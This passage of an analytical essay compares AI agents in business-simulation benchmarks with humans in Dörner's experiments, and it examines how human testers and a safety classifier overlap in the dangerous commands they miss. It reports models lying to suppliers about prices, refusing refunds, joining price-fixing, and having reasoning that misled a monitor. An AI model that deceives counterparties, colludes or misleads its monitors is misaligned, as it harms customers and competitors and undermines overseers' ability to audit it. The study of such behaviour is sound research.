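The best models may forecast better than most of Dörner's participants. The strongest agents in CEO-Bench write programs that predict customer losses and future cash under different scenarios. An adviser in Tanaland who had written such a program for food and population would have foreseen the famine, if the program contained the right connections. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compares five models with people on uncertainty, risk and set-shifting, which is the ability to drop a rule when it stops working. It concludes that the models make near-optimal decisions but learn differently from people. Set-shifting is roughly the opposite of methodism, so models may be less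 prone to that error, at least in short laboratory tasks.

Studying ballistic action requires a simulation in which results arrive late. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides one, built from 98,843 real product records. A model runs an online shop for 365 days. It receives news of supplier events promptly but the outcomes of customers' orders only later, so it has to go back to earlier decisions. The study covers 48 runs, with eight models and two ways of running them. Its design would allow researchers to count how often a model goes back, as they could have done with MORO's development workers.

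The clearest difference from Lohhausen is the goal. Vending-Bench's instructions state that only the model's bank balance at the end of the year counts, whereas a Lohhausen mayor had to work out what prosperity meant and might have worried about the citizens. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. It also refused customers refunds. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing in all six games in which it competed with other models. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone. An operator who looked only at the balance would conclude that the newer Opus 5.5 was simply worse.

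For the operator, these lies are a side effect of setting a precise target. They also show how much an auditor depends on being able to follow a model's reasoning. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. From the emails alone, an auditor could tell that a price was wrong but not whether the model had invented it. An auditor therefore needs some equivalent of the mayors' thinking aloud. But written reasoning can also mislead readers, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor.

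### When the person and the machine miss the same thing

If people and AI systems make different errors, each can catch some of the other's. Suppose a classifier misses 10 per cent of dangerous commands and an operator misses 50 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, only 5 per cent get past both. If the operator misses everything that the classifier misses, 10 per cent get past both, the same as with the classifier alone.

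Anthropic's experiment with the testers provides a rare measurement, because auto mode judged the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 937 of them. The company also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
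| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that auto mode caught, but only 5 per cent (6 of 116) of those it missed. If the misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers and auto mode therefore tended somewhat to miss the same commands, perhaps because the commands a classifier misses also look harmless to a person. Adding a tester to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

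That is a poor result for the attention people gave, though they were tired and judging single commands. Someone who knows the business could still catch errors of another kind. One AI agent bought a live fish for a vending kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, along with a PlayStation and several bottles of wine. A shopkeeper would have noticed that the kiosk had no use for the fish. The kiosk's supervisor was a second AI agent in the role of chief executive, and the business was still ruined, as Futurism reports.

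In auto mode, Claude Code returns to asking the operator for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can make no progress. By then the operator may not have looked at the session for hours. They will be less worn down by routine requests than Anthropic's testers were, but they will also know less about what the agent has been doing, and the commands they review will come from a session in which the classifier has already blocked several actions.
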